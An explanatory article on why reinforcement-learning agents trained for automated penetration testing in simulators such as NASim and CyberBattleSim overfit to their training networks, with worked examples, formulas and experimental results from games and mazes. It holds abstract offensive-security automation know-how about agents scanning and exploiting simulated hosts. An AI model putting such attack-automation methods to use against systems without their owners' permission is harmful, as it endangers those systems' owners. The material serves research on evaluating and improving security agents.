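# Why reinforcement-learning attack agents overfit to their training networks, and how to diagnose it

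## Attack agents, simulated networks and what generalisation means

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before an intruder does. Testers mostly look for combinations of weaknesses, on one machine or across several, that together give more access than any single weakness would, according to the *penetration testing* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. The work is slow and needs scarce experts. Because it consists of many small decisions, each of which affects what the tester can do later, researchers have tried to automate it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to prefer the actions that earned more.

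An attack agent is a program that chooses the attacker's actions in a real or simulated network. Many agents trained with reinforcement learning reach their goal almost every time on their training network but fail on one that a human tester would consider practically the same. These agents have overfitted, meaning that they have learned something about their training network that is of no use elsewhere.

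### The simulated network

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) divides a penetration test into reconnaissance, scanning for weaknesses, exploitation to gain a first foothold, privilege escalation to reach critical machines, and a written report. Simulators omit the report and greatly simplify the other stages. The most widely used simulator is NASim, the Network Attack Simulator. Schwartz built it for his honours thesis under Hanna Kurniawati, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and the two released it publicly in 2019. Speed was the main reason to simulate. On Schwartz's laptop, NASim ran at least 17,000 actions a second, compared with roughly four scans a second between two virtual machines.

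A NASim network consists of machines, called hosts, grouped into subnets. Hosts in the same subnet can all exchange traffic. Firewalls between subnets allow some services and block others, with separate rules for each direction. The topology describes which hosts and subnets exist and which can reach which. Each host runs a selection of services, and a few hosts are sensitive, which makes them the attacker's goal.

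A scan reveals which services a host runs. An exploit targets one service on one host, and it works only if the attacker can reach the host, the host runs that service, the firewall allows the traffic and a random draw succeeds. After compromising a host, the attacker can reach the other hosts in the same subnet and those in neighbouring subnets. According to the change list in NASim's *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator’s documentation!*, version 0.7 added privilege escalation, which raises the attacker's rights on a host it already controls.

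In a real test, the attacker discovers the topology bit by bit and doesn't know a host's configuration until it is scanned. Schwartz partly relaxed this by giving his agents every address and connection from the start and hiding only the services. He argued that a client who orders a test can supply the topology, and that the agent's input would otherwise have to grow as it found more machines. Later versions hide the topology too.

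Three other simulators matter for the evidence on overfitting. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, in which the attacker starts with control of one machine and tries to take over others. *CybORG*, by Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021), put attacking and defending agents into a shared scenario that could run either as a simulation or on virtual machines, but *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the public release contains only the simulator. In *NetSecGame*, from the Stratosphere Laboratory at the Czech Technical University in Prague, the attacker must also find data and exfiltrate it (copy it out of the network).

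### Rewards, policies and how agents learn them

The state is the full situation at a given step: for each host, what it runs, whether the attacker can reach it and whether the attacker controls it. An action is one of the moves above with a target attached, such as "scan this host". After every action the simulator hands back a reward, which in NASim is the value of any newly compromised host minus the cost of the action. One run from the starting position to the goal, or to a step limit, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

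$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

In penetration testing, the agent receives only a partial and sometimes very limited observation of the state, so the formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly extreme case, since its simulator reports only the outcome of each action. The agent then needs memory, because the right move can depend on what it learned ten steps earlier. The usual remedies are to append past observations to the current one or to use a neural network with an internal memory.

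Two families of learning method recur in this field. Value learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, the standard version, corrects its estimate after every step by moving it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

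Here $s'$ is the state that followed. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value, but occasionally picks one at random to explore. The simplest form of the method stores these values in a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, so it can't apply what it learned in one state to similar states. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which can in principle do this.

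Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy directly. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t \,\right]$$

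where $\hat A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better than expected the action was. Large steps in this direction can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), therefore compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues call PPO the de facto choice for penetration testing. Both methods improve the return on whatever networks the training episodes happen to supply. Neither update contains a term for any other network.

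### From one network to a distribution of networks

To speak of generalisation at all, one needs a model with more than one network in it. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, provided it with quite another application in mind, a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. They called the hidden, unchanging parameter the context. For an attack agent the context $c$ is the network itself, or more exactly those features of it that are fixed within an episode and vary between episodes. At the start of each episode the simulator draws $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$, and the agent then acts in that network until the episode ends. If $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on network $c$, the goal is to maximise

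$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[ R(\pi, c) \right]$$

NASimJax models penetration testing in this form and hides $c$ from the agent, which has to scan the network to work out what sort of network it is in. Training on a single network is the special case in which $p(c)$ puts all its probability on one $c$.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this model to organise the wider literature. One splits the contexts into training networks, on which the agent learns, and held-out networks, which serve only for testing. Performance on a held-out network with no further learning there is zero-shot transfer. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two averages:

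$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[ R(\pi,c) \right] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[ R(\pi,c) \right]$$

One can also compute the gap using the win rate (the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches its goal) instead of the return. A policy that wins 95% of episodes on its training networks and 30% on held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

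The generalisation gap means little without the held-out score beside it because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero. Returns may also not be comparable across networks, since a network with five sensitive hosts offers more reward than one with two, whatever the agent's skill. NASimJax therefore divides rewards by the most that each network could yield. The source of the held-out networks matters too. They may be fresh draws from the generator that made the training networks, or they may come from a different distribution, which is usually a harder test. If the test networks are the training networks, the gap is zero by definition.

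"A different network" can mean several things, and they make very different demands on an agent.

| What changes | What differs on the held-out network | Does the old attack path still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Names or addresses of hosts and subnets | Yes, after swapping the names |
| Order | Position of each host in the list the agent reads | Yes, after swapping the positions |
| Wiring | Which subnets connect, and what the firewalls admit | Perhaps not; a link may be gone, or a shorter route open |
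| Size | Number of hosts or subnets | Sometimes; the lists of inputs and actions change length too |
| Host configurations | Operating systems, services and processes | The route may survive, but the exploits along it change |
| Goal location | Which hosts are sensitive | The early steps may survive, the last ones do not |

An identifier is any name, address or list position that distinguishes a host without describing it. If only the hosts' identifiers or order change, the attack problem stays the same. An invariant policy makes the same choices when hosts are renamed or reordered, so any drop in its score after such a change must come from chance. The remaining changes alter the problem itself. The best attack on the new network may be longer or less likely to succeed, so even a perfectly good policy may earn a lower return. Kirk and colleagues assume a fixed set of actions, but an attack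 agent's actions refer to particular hosts, so the set changes with the size of the network. Simulators with networks of varying size tend to pad the action list with dummy actions.

Published tests often mix these changes. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tabulates eleven papers on attacking and defending agents, eight of which tested fully on unseen network variants. Some rewired the network but kept the number of hosts, while others changed that number. In much of this work, more than one of network size, target placement, observation encoding and objective changed at once, so the cause of a fall in score cannot be identified.

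### Why agents trained and tested on the same network

One of the five questions Schwartz set out to answer in 2018 was how general the approach is: "Does it work on different network configurations?" He designed three networks, each with 16 hosts, five exploitable services and two sensitive hosts. He trained two variants of tabular Q-learning and a DQN from scratch for two minutes on each network, then ran each of the nine resulting policies 30 times on the network it was trained on.

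The DQN policies solved every run, and the table-based ones solved between 90% and 100%. Solving a run did not always take skill, since an agent acting at random solved 97% of runs on the simplest network when given 500 steps (and 53% and 40% on the other two). The returns are more informative. Each sensitive host added 10 points and each action subtracted 1, so an attacker who took both sensitive hosts with the minimum of three exploits scored 17. On the simplest network, the random agent's best run scored −49, while the best runs of the DQN and of one table-based policy scored exactly 17. A single scan would have lowered that score. These policies did not need to scan the network because they had already learned it.

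During the evaluation, the agents still took a random action 5% of the time. Schwartz wrote that this was partly to avoid overfitting to the scenario. Random actions test whether a policy can recover from an unfamiliar position on its own network, but not whether it works on a different network. His experiments with larger numbers of hosts and services used ten randomly generated networks for each setting, and he again trained a new policy for every network.

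From these results Schwartz concluded that the method works on different configurations. He conceded that three topologies were few, but expected reinforcement learning to generalise to others because a single algorithm design had mastered many different games. However, in the Atari work he had in mind, the researchers trained a separate neural network for each game. That work and his own experiments support only the claim that the same algorithm can learn each new problem from scratch, and the thesis's conclusion does use the phrase "the same algorithm". The experiments did not test whether one trained policy works on many computer networks.

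The difference comes down to where one puts the maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[ \max_{\pi} R(\pi,c) \right] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[ R(\pi,c) \right]$$

The left side, which Schwartz estimated for a handful of networks, uses the best policy for each network, while the right side uses a single policy for all of them. The left side is usually larger even if learning is flawless, because a specialist policy can go straight to the goal, while a general policy must spend actions on scanning to identify the network. Some of the drop in a specialist's performance on a new network therefore comes from lacking information about that network. A flawless general policy would have the same loss, so only the rest of the drop is overfitting.

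A specialist policy trained on one network is appropriate when the aim is to audit a single known network and a faithful simulation of it exists. However, building that simulation requires knowing which services run on which hosts, which is a large part of what a penetration test is supposed to find out.

The habit of testing agents on their training networks persisted partly because reinforcement learning had developed around benchmarks, such as Atari games, where researchers evaluated a policy in the same environment in which it had trained. The attack simulators also made this easy, because the static scenarios in NASim's *Benchmark Scenarios* are identical every time they load, and CyberBattleSim takes a fixed topology as one of its settings. In *NASimEmu* (2023), Janisch, Pevný and Lisý objected that existing frameworks often measured agents on their training data, and two years later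 Simon, Libin and Mees still found that the studies closest to their own typically used fixed topologies. Simulators that generate varied networks have since become available.

When Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021, its researchers wrote that hiding most of the network from the agent keeps it from overfitting to some global features of that network but does not stop it from memorising a fixed sequence of actions.

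## How a fixed path through one network earns full reward

A memorised sequence of actions can earn an agent as much reward as real skill on the network where the agent learned it. The example below is invented and small enough to check by hand.

### Three policies with the same score

An attacker has to get through three stages. At each stage it can reach four hosts, and its observation lists them in some order, with each host's name and a few of its features. One of the four leads to the next stage or, at the third stage, to the goal. An attack succeeds if it targets that host and otherwise achieves nothing. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, each step subtracts 1, and the episode ends after three steps, so a single wrong choice puts the goal out of reach. In the training network, the right host is always first in the list. It is also the only one of the four connected to a second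 subnet, which is why attacking it lets the attacker advance.

The simplest policy attacks the first reachable host. In training it makes three correct attacks and returns 100 − 3 = 97. On a new network with the hosts in random order, the first host is the right one with probability 1/4 at each stage, so the policy reaches the goal with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64. After a wrong attack it attacks the same host again, so the episode lasts three steps whatever happens, and the expected return is

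$$\frac{1}{64}\times 100 - 3 \approx -1.44$$

A lookup table that stores the name of the right host for each stage also earns a return of 97 in training. On a new network, the hosts have new names, so no entry in the table applies. Its choices are then unrelated to which host is right, so it too succeeds on one in 64 networks.

The remaining policy attacks the host with a connection to a second subnet. It earns a return of 97 on the training network and on every other network of this kind. It works because the connection opens the next stage of the attack. If the policy had instead relied on a feature such as an operating system that the right hosts happened to share, it would have been another shortcut.

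On the training network, all three policies attack the same hosts in the same order, visit the same states and collect the same rewards. Training reward therefore cannot distinguish them, however long training lasts. The agent learns whichever policy is easiest for its neural network to learn, and attacking the first host is about as easy as a rule can be because it ignores the observation.

Agents do pick up cues of this kind. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to answer factual questions with a search tool and mathematical ones by running code. A particular marker accompanied the factual questions in training, and when the researchers appended it to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) write in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that changing the list order by re-indexing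 the hosts can be enough to leave some defending agents no better than random.

### What a second training network eliminates

Suppose that training alternates between the original network and a second one whose hosts are in random order. Attacking the first host works throughout the second network with probability 1/64. Otherwise it returns −3 there, which lowers its average over the two networks to 47. The same goes for any other path fixed by list position. Each network has exactly one working path among the 64 of this kind, so usually none of them works in both.

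| Policy | One training network | Two training networks, average | New network, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the first reachable host | 97 | 47 (usually) | −1.44 |
| Look up the host's name | 97 | 97 | −1.44 |
| Attack the host with a second connection | 97 | 97 | 97 |

The lookup table still works when more training networks are added, because each added network requires only three more entries. With $N$ training networks, the table has $3N$ entries and earns a reward of 97 on each network. A large enough $N$ may make the table harder to learn than the general rule, but the reward does not penalize using the table. If the simulator draws a new network for every episode, the table is useless even in training because no entry applies twice.

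One remedy is to remove the names from the observation. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this idea on a cart that has to balance a pole. The observation had four useful features and eight spurious ones, and at test time noise replaced the spurious ones. A version of PPO that received only the four useful features could not learn the shortcut, and the survey calls this restriction remarkably effective. However, it requires knowing beforehand which features are spurious.

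Removing names may also not be enough, because an agent can use anything that identifies a network to look up a memorized path. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained a policy with memory on 128 mazes with hidden walls and goals. Such a policy can identify the training maze from its own movements, then follow the route it learned there. The trained policy solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. Experiments in NetSecGame test attack agents for this kind of lookup directly by changing only the addresses.

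### When the rule transfers but is slow

The three-step limit makes the example harsher than most simulators. If the episode instead continues after a mistake and the agent remembers which hosts it has tried, it can work down the list at each stage until an attack succeeds. The right host is equally likely to be first, second, third or fourth, so each stage takes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 attacks on average, and the whole network takes 7.5. The expected return is 92.5, compared with 97 in training.

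This policy eventually reaches the goal on every network, so its rule transfers, but it is slow and often fails when the step limit is short. On shuffled networks it wins 100% of episodes with a limit of twelve steps, 69% with eight, 31% with six and 1.6% with three. A policy can therefore have a low win rate even though its rule transfers.

A policy that attacks the first reachable host needs memory, because without it the policy keeps attacking the same wrong host until the episode ends.

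### Policy confounding: correlations that come from the agent's habits

The misleading regularity in the example so far was part of the training network, but an agent can also produce one by its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles on one way of doing a task, it keeps seeing the same few situations. Within those situations, things that are unrelated in general become perfectly correlated, and the agent can come to rely on the correlation.

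Their definition starts from a state representation $\Phi$, which keeps some of the variables that describe a state and drops the others. A representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next represented state, whatever state the agent is in. It is $\pi$-Markov if they are enough in the states that policy $\pi$ actually visits. That is a weaker demand, and fewer variables may meet it. Policy $\pi$ confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

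$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the corresponding inequality holds for the transition probabilities. The left side is the reward in states that the policy visits and that share the kept values. The right side, with the do-operator from causal inference, covers every state that shares those values, including states the policy never enters. Suau and colleagues prove that if a $\pi$-Markov representation manages with only part of a minimal Markov representation's variables, the policy has confounded it. They also show that a $\pi$-Markov representation can contain a variable that is irrelevant to the task, such as a clock.

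The clock is the case that matters for a fixed attack path. Take the invented training network with a limit of twelve steps, and call the right hosts A, B and C. If every attack succeeds, the attacker is at stage one on step one, at stage two on step two and at stage three on step three. The step number then does the work of the stage, and a policy can attack A, B and C in turn without looking at the network. On step three, attacking C earns 99 (the goal minus the cost of the step). But if one forces the step number to be three and leaves the attacker's position open, the result depends on that position:

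$$R^{\pi}(t{=}3,\ C) = 99, \qquad R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(t{=}3),\ C) \in \{99,\,-1\}$$

If the attack on A fails once by chance, a policy that reads the stage repeats the attack and earns a return of 96. The policy that relies on the clock moves on to B, which it can't reach yet, and then to C. It fails on its own training network, even though no host has moved or been renamed. Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, because the agent has met an unfamiliar path through a familiar environment.

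A small maze demonstrates the effect. At the start the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it must later go to the goal of that colour. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it always takes one route for green and another for purple, its location gives the same information. To test the agents, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one route onto the other. Agents trained with PPO at first improved in both versions of the maze, but their return in the icy version fell after they had settled on fixed routes.

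To check the cause, the researchers fed the policy network the same remembered observations with the signal switched, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected them in the far corner of the maze, where the agent has to choose its goal. By 100,000 steps, the agent had unlearned this correct use of the signal, which now affected its actions only at the start. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but all three test mazes were designed to expose it, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far it occurs in realistic settings.

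Policy confounding does not explain all the failures in the invented example. In the training network, the right host comes first and has the same name whatever the agent does. An agent could therefore recover from every detour on that network and still fail when the hosts are reordered. Suau and colleagues point out that a learner that stores every state as a separate table entry drops no variables and so avoids policy confounding. Its entries are still useless on a network with new names.

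### The epistemic POMDP: what few training networks leave hidden

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) focuses on what the agent does not know. After training, many different environments are still consistent with what the agent has seen. Even if it sees the whole state at test time, it may not know which of these environments it is in, so the task is in effect partially observable. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge".

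Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the evidence from the training networks and $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$ the probability, given that evidence, that the true environment is $\mathcal{M}$. Each $\mathcal{M}$ is a whole family of networks with its own regularities, and not one particular network. An episode begins with a draw of $\mathcal{M}$ from this distribution. The agent then acts in $\mathcal{M}$ and observes the state $s$, but not $\mathcal{M}$ itself. A policy's value in this problem is

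$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in $\mathcal{M}$. If the prior beliefs behind the distribution are right, this value equals the expected return at test time. The policy that solves the epistemic POMDP is then the best possible policy for generalisation, given the training evidence.

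In the invented example, suppose the right host is either always the one with a second connection or always the first in the list, and that these two possibilities are equally likely. The training network fits both because its right host has a second connection and is also first in the list. On a new network, these are two different hosts, and the agent can retry with no step limit.

A policy that commits to one of the two rules without checking wins half the time and otherwise attacks wrong hosts forever. A better policy first attacks the host with the second connection and, if that fails, attacks the first host in the list at this and every later stage. It needs three steps in one world and four in the other, for an average return of 96.5. A policy without memory can choose between the two hosts at random with equal probability at every step. It needs two attacks per stage on average, for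 an average return of 94.

All of these policies earn a return of 97 on the training network. Both rules select the same host there, so the coin makes no difference and the switch never happens. Ordinary training therefore doesn't reward an agent for learning what to do when its rule fails.

Ghosh and colleagues observed this in an experiment that closely resembles the variant with retries. Their agent had to name the type of clothing in a picture and could guess again after each mistake, with a penalty of 1 per wrong guess. They trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. Even guessing at random after a first mistake worked better, and an agent that tried each label once, from most to least likely, did much better, although it and the DQN had done equally well in training.

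They also derive the best policy for an agent that cannot remember its guesses. With no discounting, it should choose label $y$ for picture $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})}$$

Suppose that at one stage of the attack, the agent gives the first host a 0.7 probability of being the right one and the other three 0.1 each. Elimination then takes 1.6 attacks on average. The square-root rule attacks the first host 47% of the time and takes 3.2 attacks on average, while choosing uniformly at random takes 4. An agent that always attacks the first host never gets past this stage in 30% of cases.

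Under uncertainty, the best action can even be one that is suboptimal in every possible world. Ghosh and colleagues prove this for policies without memory, using two worlds with opposite rewards, where the only good choice is an action that neither world's best policy ever takes. Scanning can be such an action. Suppose the invented network also offers a scan that takes one step and reveals the right host at the current stage. On any network the agent already knows, the scan wastes a step. On an unfamiliar one, a scan and an attack take two steps per stage instead of an average of 2.5, and the return rises from 92.5 to 94. Training on a single network thus teaches the agent not to scan, as happened with Schwartz's policies, even though it needs to scan on other networks.

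This hidden information differs from the context that a simulator conceals, which an agent has to scan for no matter how many networks it has trained on. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes this distinction between meta-reinforcement learning and epistemic POMDPs. In meta-reinforcement learning, where agents train on a given distribution of tasks, the uncertainty is inherent in the problem, while in an epistemic POMDP it comes only from limited knowledge. Training on more varied networks would reduce this epistemic uncertainty. In the two-world example, a single reordered training network would show which rule is right.

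### Exploration and randomised policies

The theories make different predictions about exploration. If policy confounding causes the overfitting, training the agent on more varied paths through the same networks should reduce it. Suau and colleagues found that this often works. DQN, which learns from a stored buffer of past experiences, coped well with all three altered mazes. With a buffer of 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, it failed in the icy maze because the buffer soon held only experiences from its latest habits. Continuing to take 10% of actions at random fixed this. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in two mazes but not in the third, where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door.

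In a later version of that maze, Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated that even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it arrives next to the door. Random movement alone hardly disturbs such a correlation. He proposes using the advantage instead of the raw value of an action to train the policy. When a representation lumps several states together, he shows that the advantage equals

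$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s,a) = \bigl(1 - P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \tilde Q\bigr)$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other state-action pairs in the same lump. The first factor shrinks the weight of common experiences and preserves that of rare ones. For an agent that acts correctly 90% of the time and keeps only its location, heading for the door with the key has an advantage of 0.006, and heading there without it has one of −0.994. The rare mistake weighs far more than the routine success.

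Agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three mazes, while those trained on raw values did badly. PPO already uses advantages, but it failed in the earlier experiments because most implementations rescale them within each batch of training data, which removes the weighting. When Suau switched the rescaling off, PPO worked in the altered key maze. This matters for attack agents because they are usually trained with PPO, though Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

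*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) found that exploration can also help on new contexts. In one of its tasks, four training mazes each had their own background colour and starting point. Along the best routes, each colour went with one action, and a PPO agent that solved all four mazes failed on a new colour. When the agent also trained from the other starting points, every colour occurred with every action, so it could no longer choose the right action from the colour alone. In a larger maze task, however, one agent explored more than another but generalised worse because its value estimates were less accurate. The agent that generalised better explored at the start of each episode and learned only from what came afterwards.

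Applying the same method to the invented network would break the clock policy, because some episodes would begin with the attacker already at stage two. The lookup table would still work, because the same name marks the right host at each stage no matter how the attacker got there.

The epistemic POMDP favors exploration at test time, but only where the agent is uncertain. Acting randomly everywhere is a poor substitute. Ghosh and colleagues construct a branching maze with two possible goals at opposite ends. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it. A policy that acts randomly at every fork does hardly better than chance once the maze is deep enough. In the invented network, an agent that takes a random action 5% of the time, and otherwise attacks a wrong first host, needs 80 steps on average to get through one stage. Ghosh and colleagues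 note, however, that in certain goal-reaching problems the common practice of rewarding a policy for randomness produces the best policy for one particular set of beliefs.

Agents can't compute exact beliefs over possible worlds in most tasks, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate them with a method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises disagreement between them and lets the agent choose any action that at least one of them favours. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. Zisselman and colleagues replaced the random choices with deliberate exploration. If enough of their ten policies agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, for a few steps, it follows a separate policy trained only to visit as many different places as possible. In a maze game with 200 training levels, this raised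 success on new levels from the previous best of 66% to 83%.

The exploring policy generalised well. In the maze game, it scored 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while a policy trained to reach the goal scored 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a policy trained without the reward has less to memorise. They also warn that exploring at test time is risky wherever one wrong action can do serious damage.

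Researchers have since applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot test actions itself. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats gaps in this record as uncertainty about the true environment and accounts for that uncertainty when planning.

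## What experiments in games and mazes showed about overfitting

Most measurements of overfitting in reinforcement learning come from video games and mazes, which run fast and are easy to vary. The main experiments date from 2011 to 2022, and recent work builds on their methods.

### Algorithms tuned to a benchmark

In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues gave an early warning in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who try many settings on one benchmark may end up with an algorithm that suits that benchmark and little else. They called this environment overfitting. An extreme case is a program that simply plays the known best policy for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. That program beats every program that has to learn a policy.

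Their remedy was to draw many environments from a distribution, tune the algorithm on some of them and test it on others. They demonstrated this on random variants of Mountain Car and two other standard tasks. Among other changes, the variants rescaled and shifted the agent's observations, so nobody could know their range in advance. One type of agent adapted to whatever range it met, another used a single range wide enough for every variant, and a "cheater" received the correct range. For each type, the researchers tried 3,024 settings on 25 environments and ran the best one on 100 new ones. The adaptive agent roughly matched the cheater, while the wide-range agent did badly. On a single fixed task, adapting would not have helped, because the designer could have found the range by experiment. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they chose the variants to favour the adaptive agent, so the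 result shows what their test can detect but doesn't measure how common the problem was.

They also distinguished fitting, which adapts an algorithm to the environments it is meant for, from overfitting, which adapts it to the test in ways that make it perform worse in those environments. By this standard, a specialist attack policy is overfitted only if its owner intends to use it on other networks.

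They greatly underestimated the risk that the learned policy itself would overfit its data. They expected this to be rare because a simulator can always produce fresh data, but fresh episodes on the same few levels contain no information about other levels.

### Fixed action sequences in Atari games

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examined the Atari games on which much of the field tested its agents. Almost all of these games are deterministic, meaning that each starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of actions without looking at the screen.

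To show how far this goes, they used an algorithm called the Brute, which records everything it has tried, replays the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random action in search of a better one. As a countermeasure they proposed sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of play for agents trained and scored under the same conditions.

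| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five deterministic games. Sticky actions cut its score in Asterix by 96% but hardly affected DQN. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to random starting positions, because the game is deterministic again after a random start and methods like the Brute still do well. *Dopamine* (2018), a widely used research toolkit, turned sticky actions on by default. Suau counts the Atari results among the evidence for policy confounding.

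Sticky actions test whether an agent responds to what it observes. DQN passed this test, but the games had the same layout in every episode, so the result doesn't show how it would do on a new layout. The same limitation applies to attack agents in NASim, where an exploit can fail by chance. These failures disturb a fixed sequence of attacks much as sticky actions do, but an agent that looks up the right target by its name can just try the exploit again. A high win rate despite random failures therefore rules out blind replay, but not memorisation of the network.

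### Why added randomness missed the problem

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such randomness can prevent or expose overfitting in general. Their agents moved around small mazes containing two objects that added 1 point each, two that subtracted 1 point each and a key that added 0.1 points and ended the episode. An agent that hadn't reached the key after 200 steps lost 1 point. The best possible score was 2.1 in every maze, so scores could be compared across mazes.

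In the simplest version, an empty room of nine by nine squares, agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 layouts all scored 2.1 in training. On new layouts they scored −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively, so it was impossible to tell from the training score which agent would fail.

The researchers then measured how much an agent can memorise. For each training maze, they chose at random whether each object would add or subtract points, and kept those choices whenever the maze was reused. No general rule could predict which objects to collect, so only memory could help. Agents still scored 2.0 with 1,000 such mazes and about 1.2 with 10,000, while their scores on ordinary new mazes were slightly below zero.

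Random starting positions and sticky actions during training helped a little on new mazes, but the agents still learned the mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. The same techniques also failed to detect overfitting. Badly overfitted agents that had trained without added randomness kept their high scores when the researchers added it to their training mazes. Sticky actions barely distinguished an agent trained on 10 mazes from one trained on 10,000.

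Zhang and colleagues explain this with the idea of a "soft" lookup table. A sticky action moves the agent at most one square, and the agent has probably visited that position in training because its policy is partly random. It has learned which action to take there and carries on. One agent even collected everything when the maze carried out its previous choice 99% of the time, because a direction that was right one step ago is usually still right.

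A random start can put the agent much further from its usual path. One agent trained on ten mazes with corridors solved a training maze from its normal starting point, but when started elsewhere in the same maze, it stayed stuck in a corner until time ran out. Random starts did not reveal overfitting in an agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. That agent had learned to find its way through a maze from anywhere and had separately memorised which objects were worth taking in each training maze. Zhang and colleagues say they picked these episodes by hand as illustrations, but the episodes are consistent with the average scores.

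An attack agent could similarly learn to scan and exploit hosts competently from any foothold in its training network, but memorize which hosts hold sensitive data. Moving that data to other hosts would reveal the memorization, but starting the agent from a different host would not.

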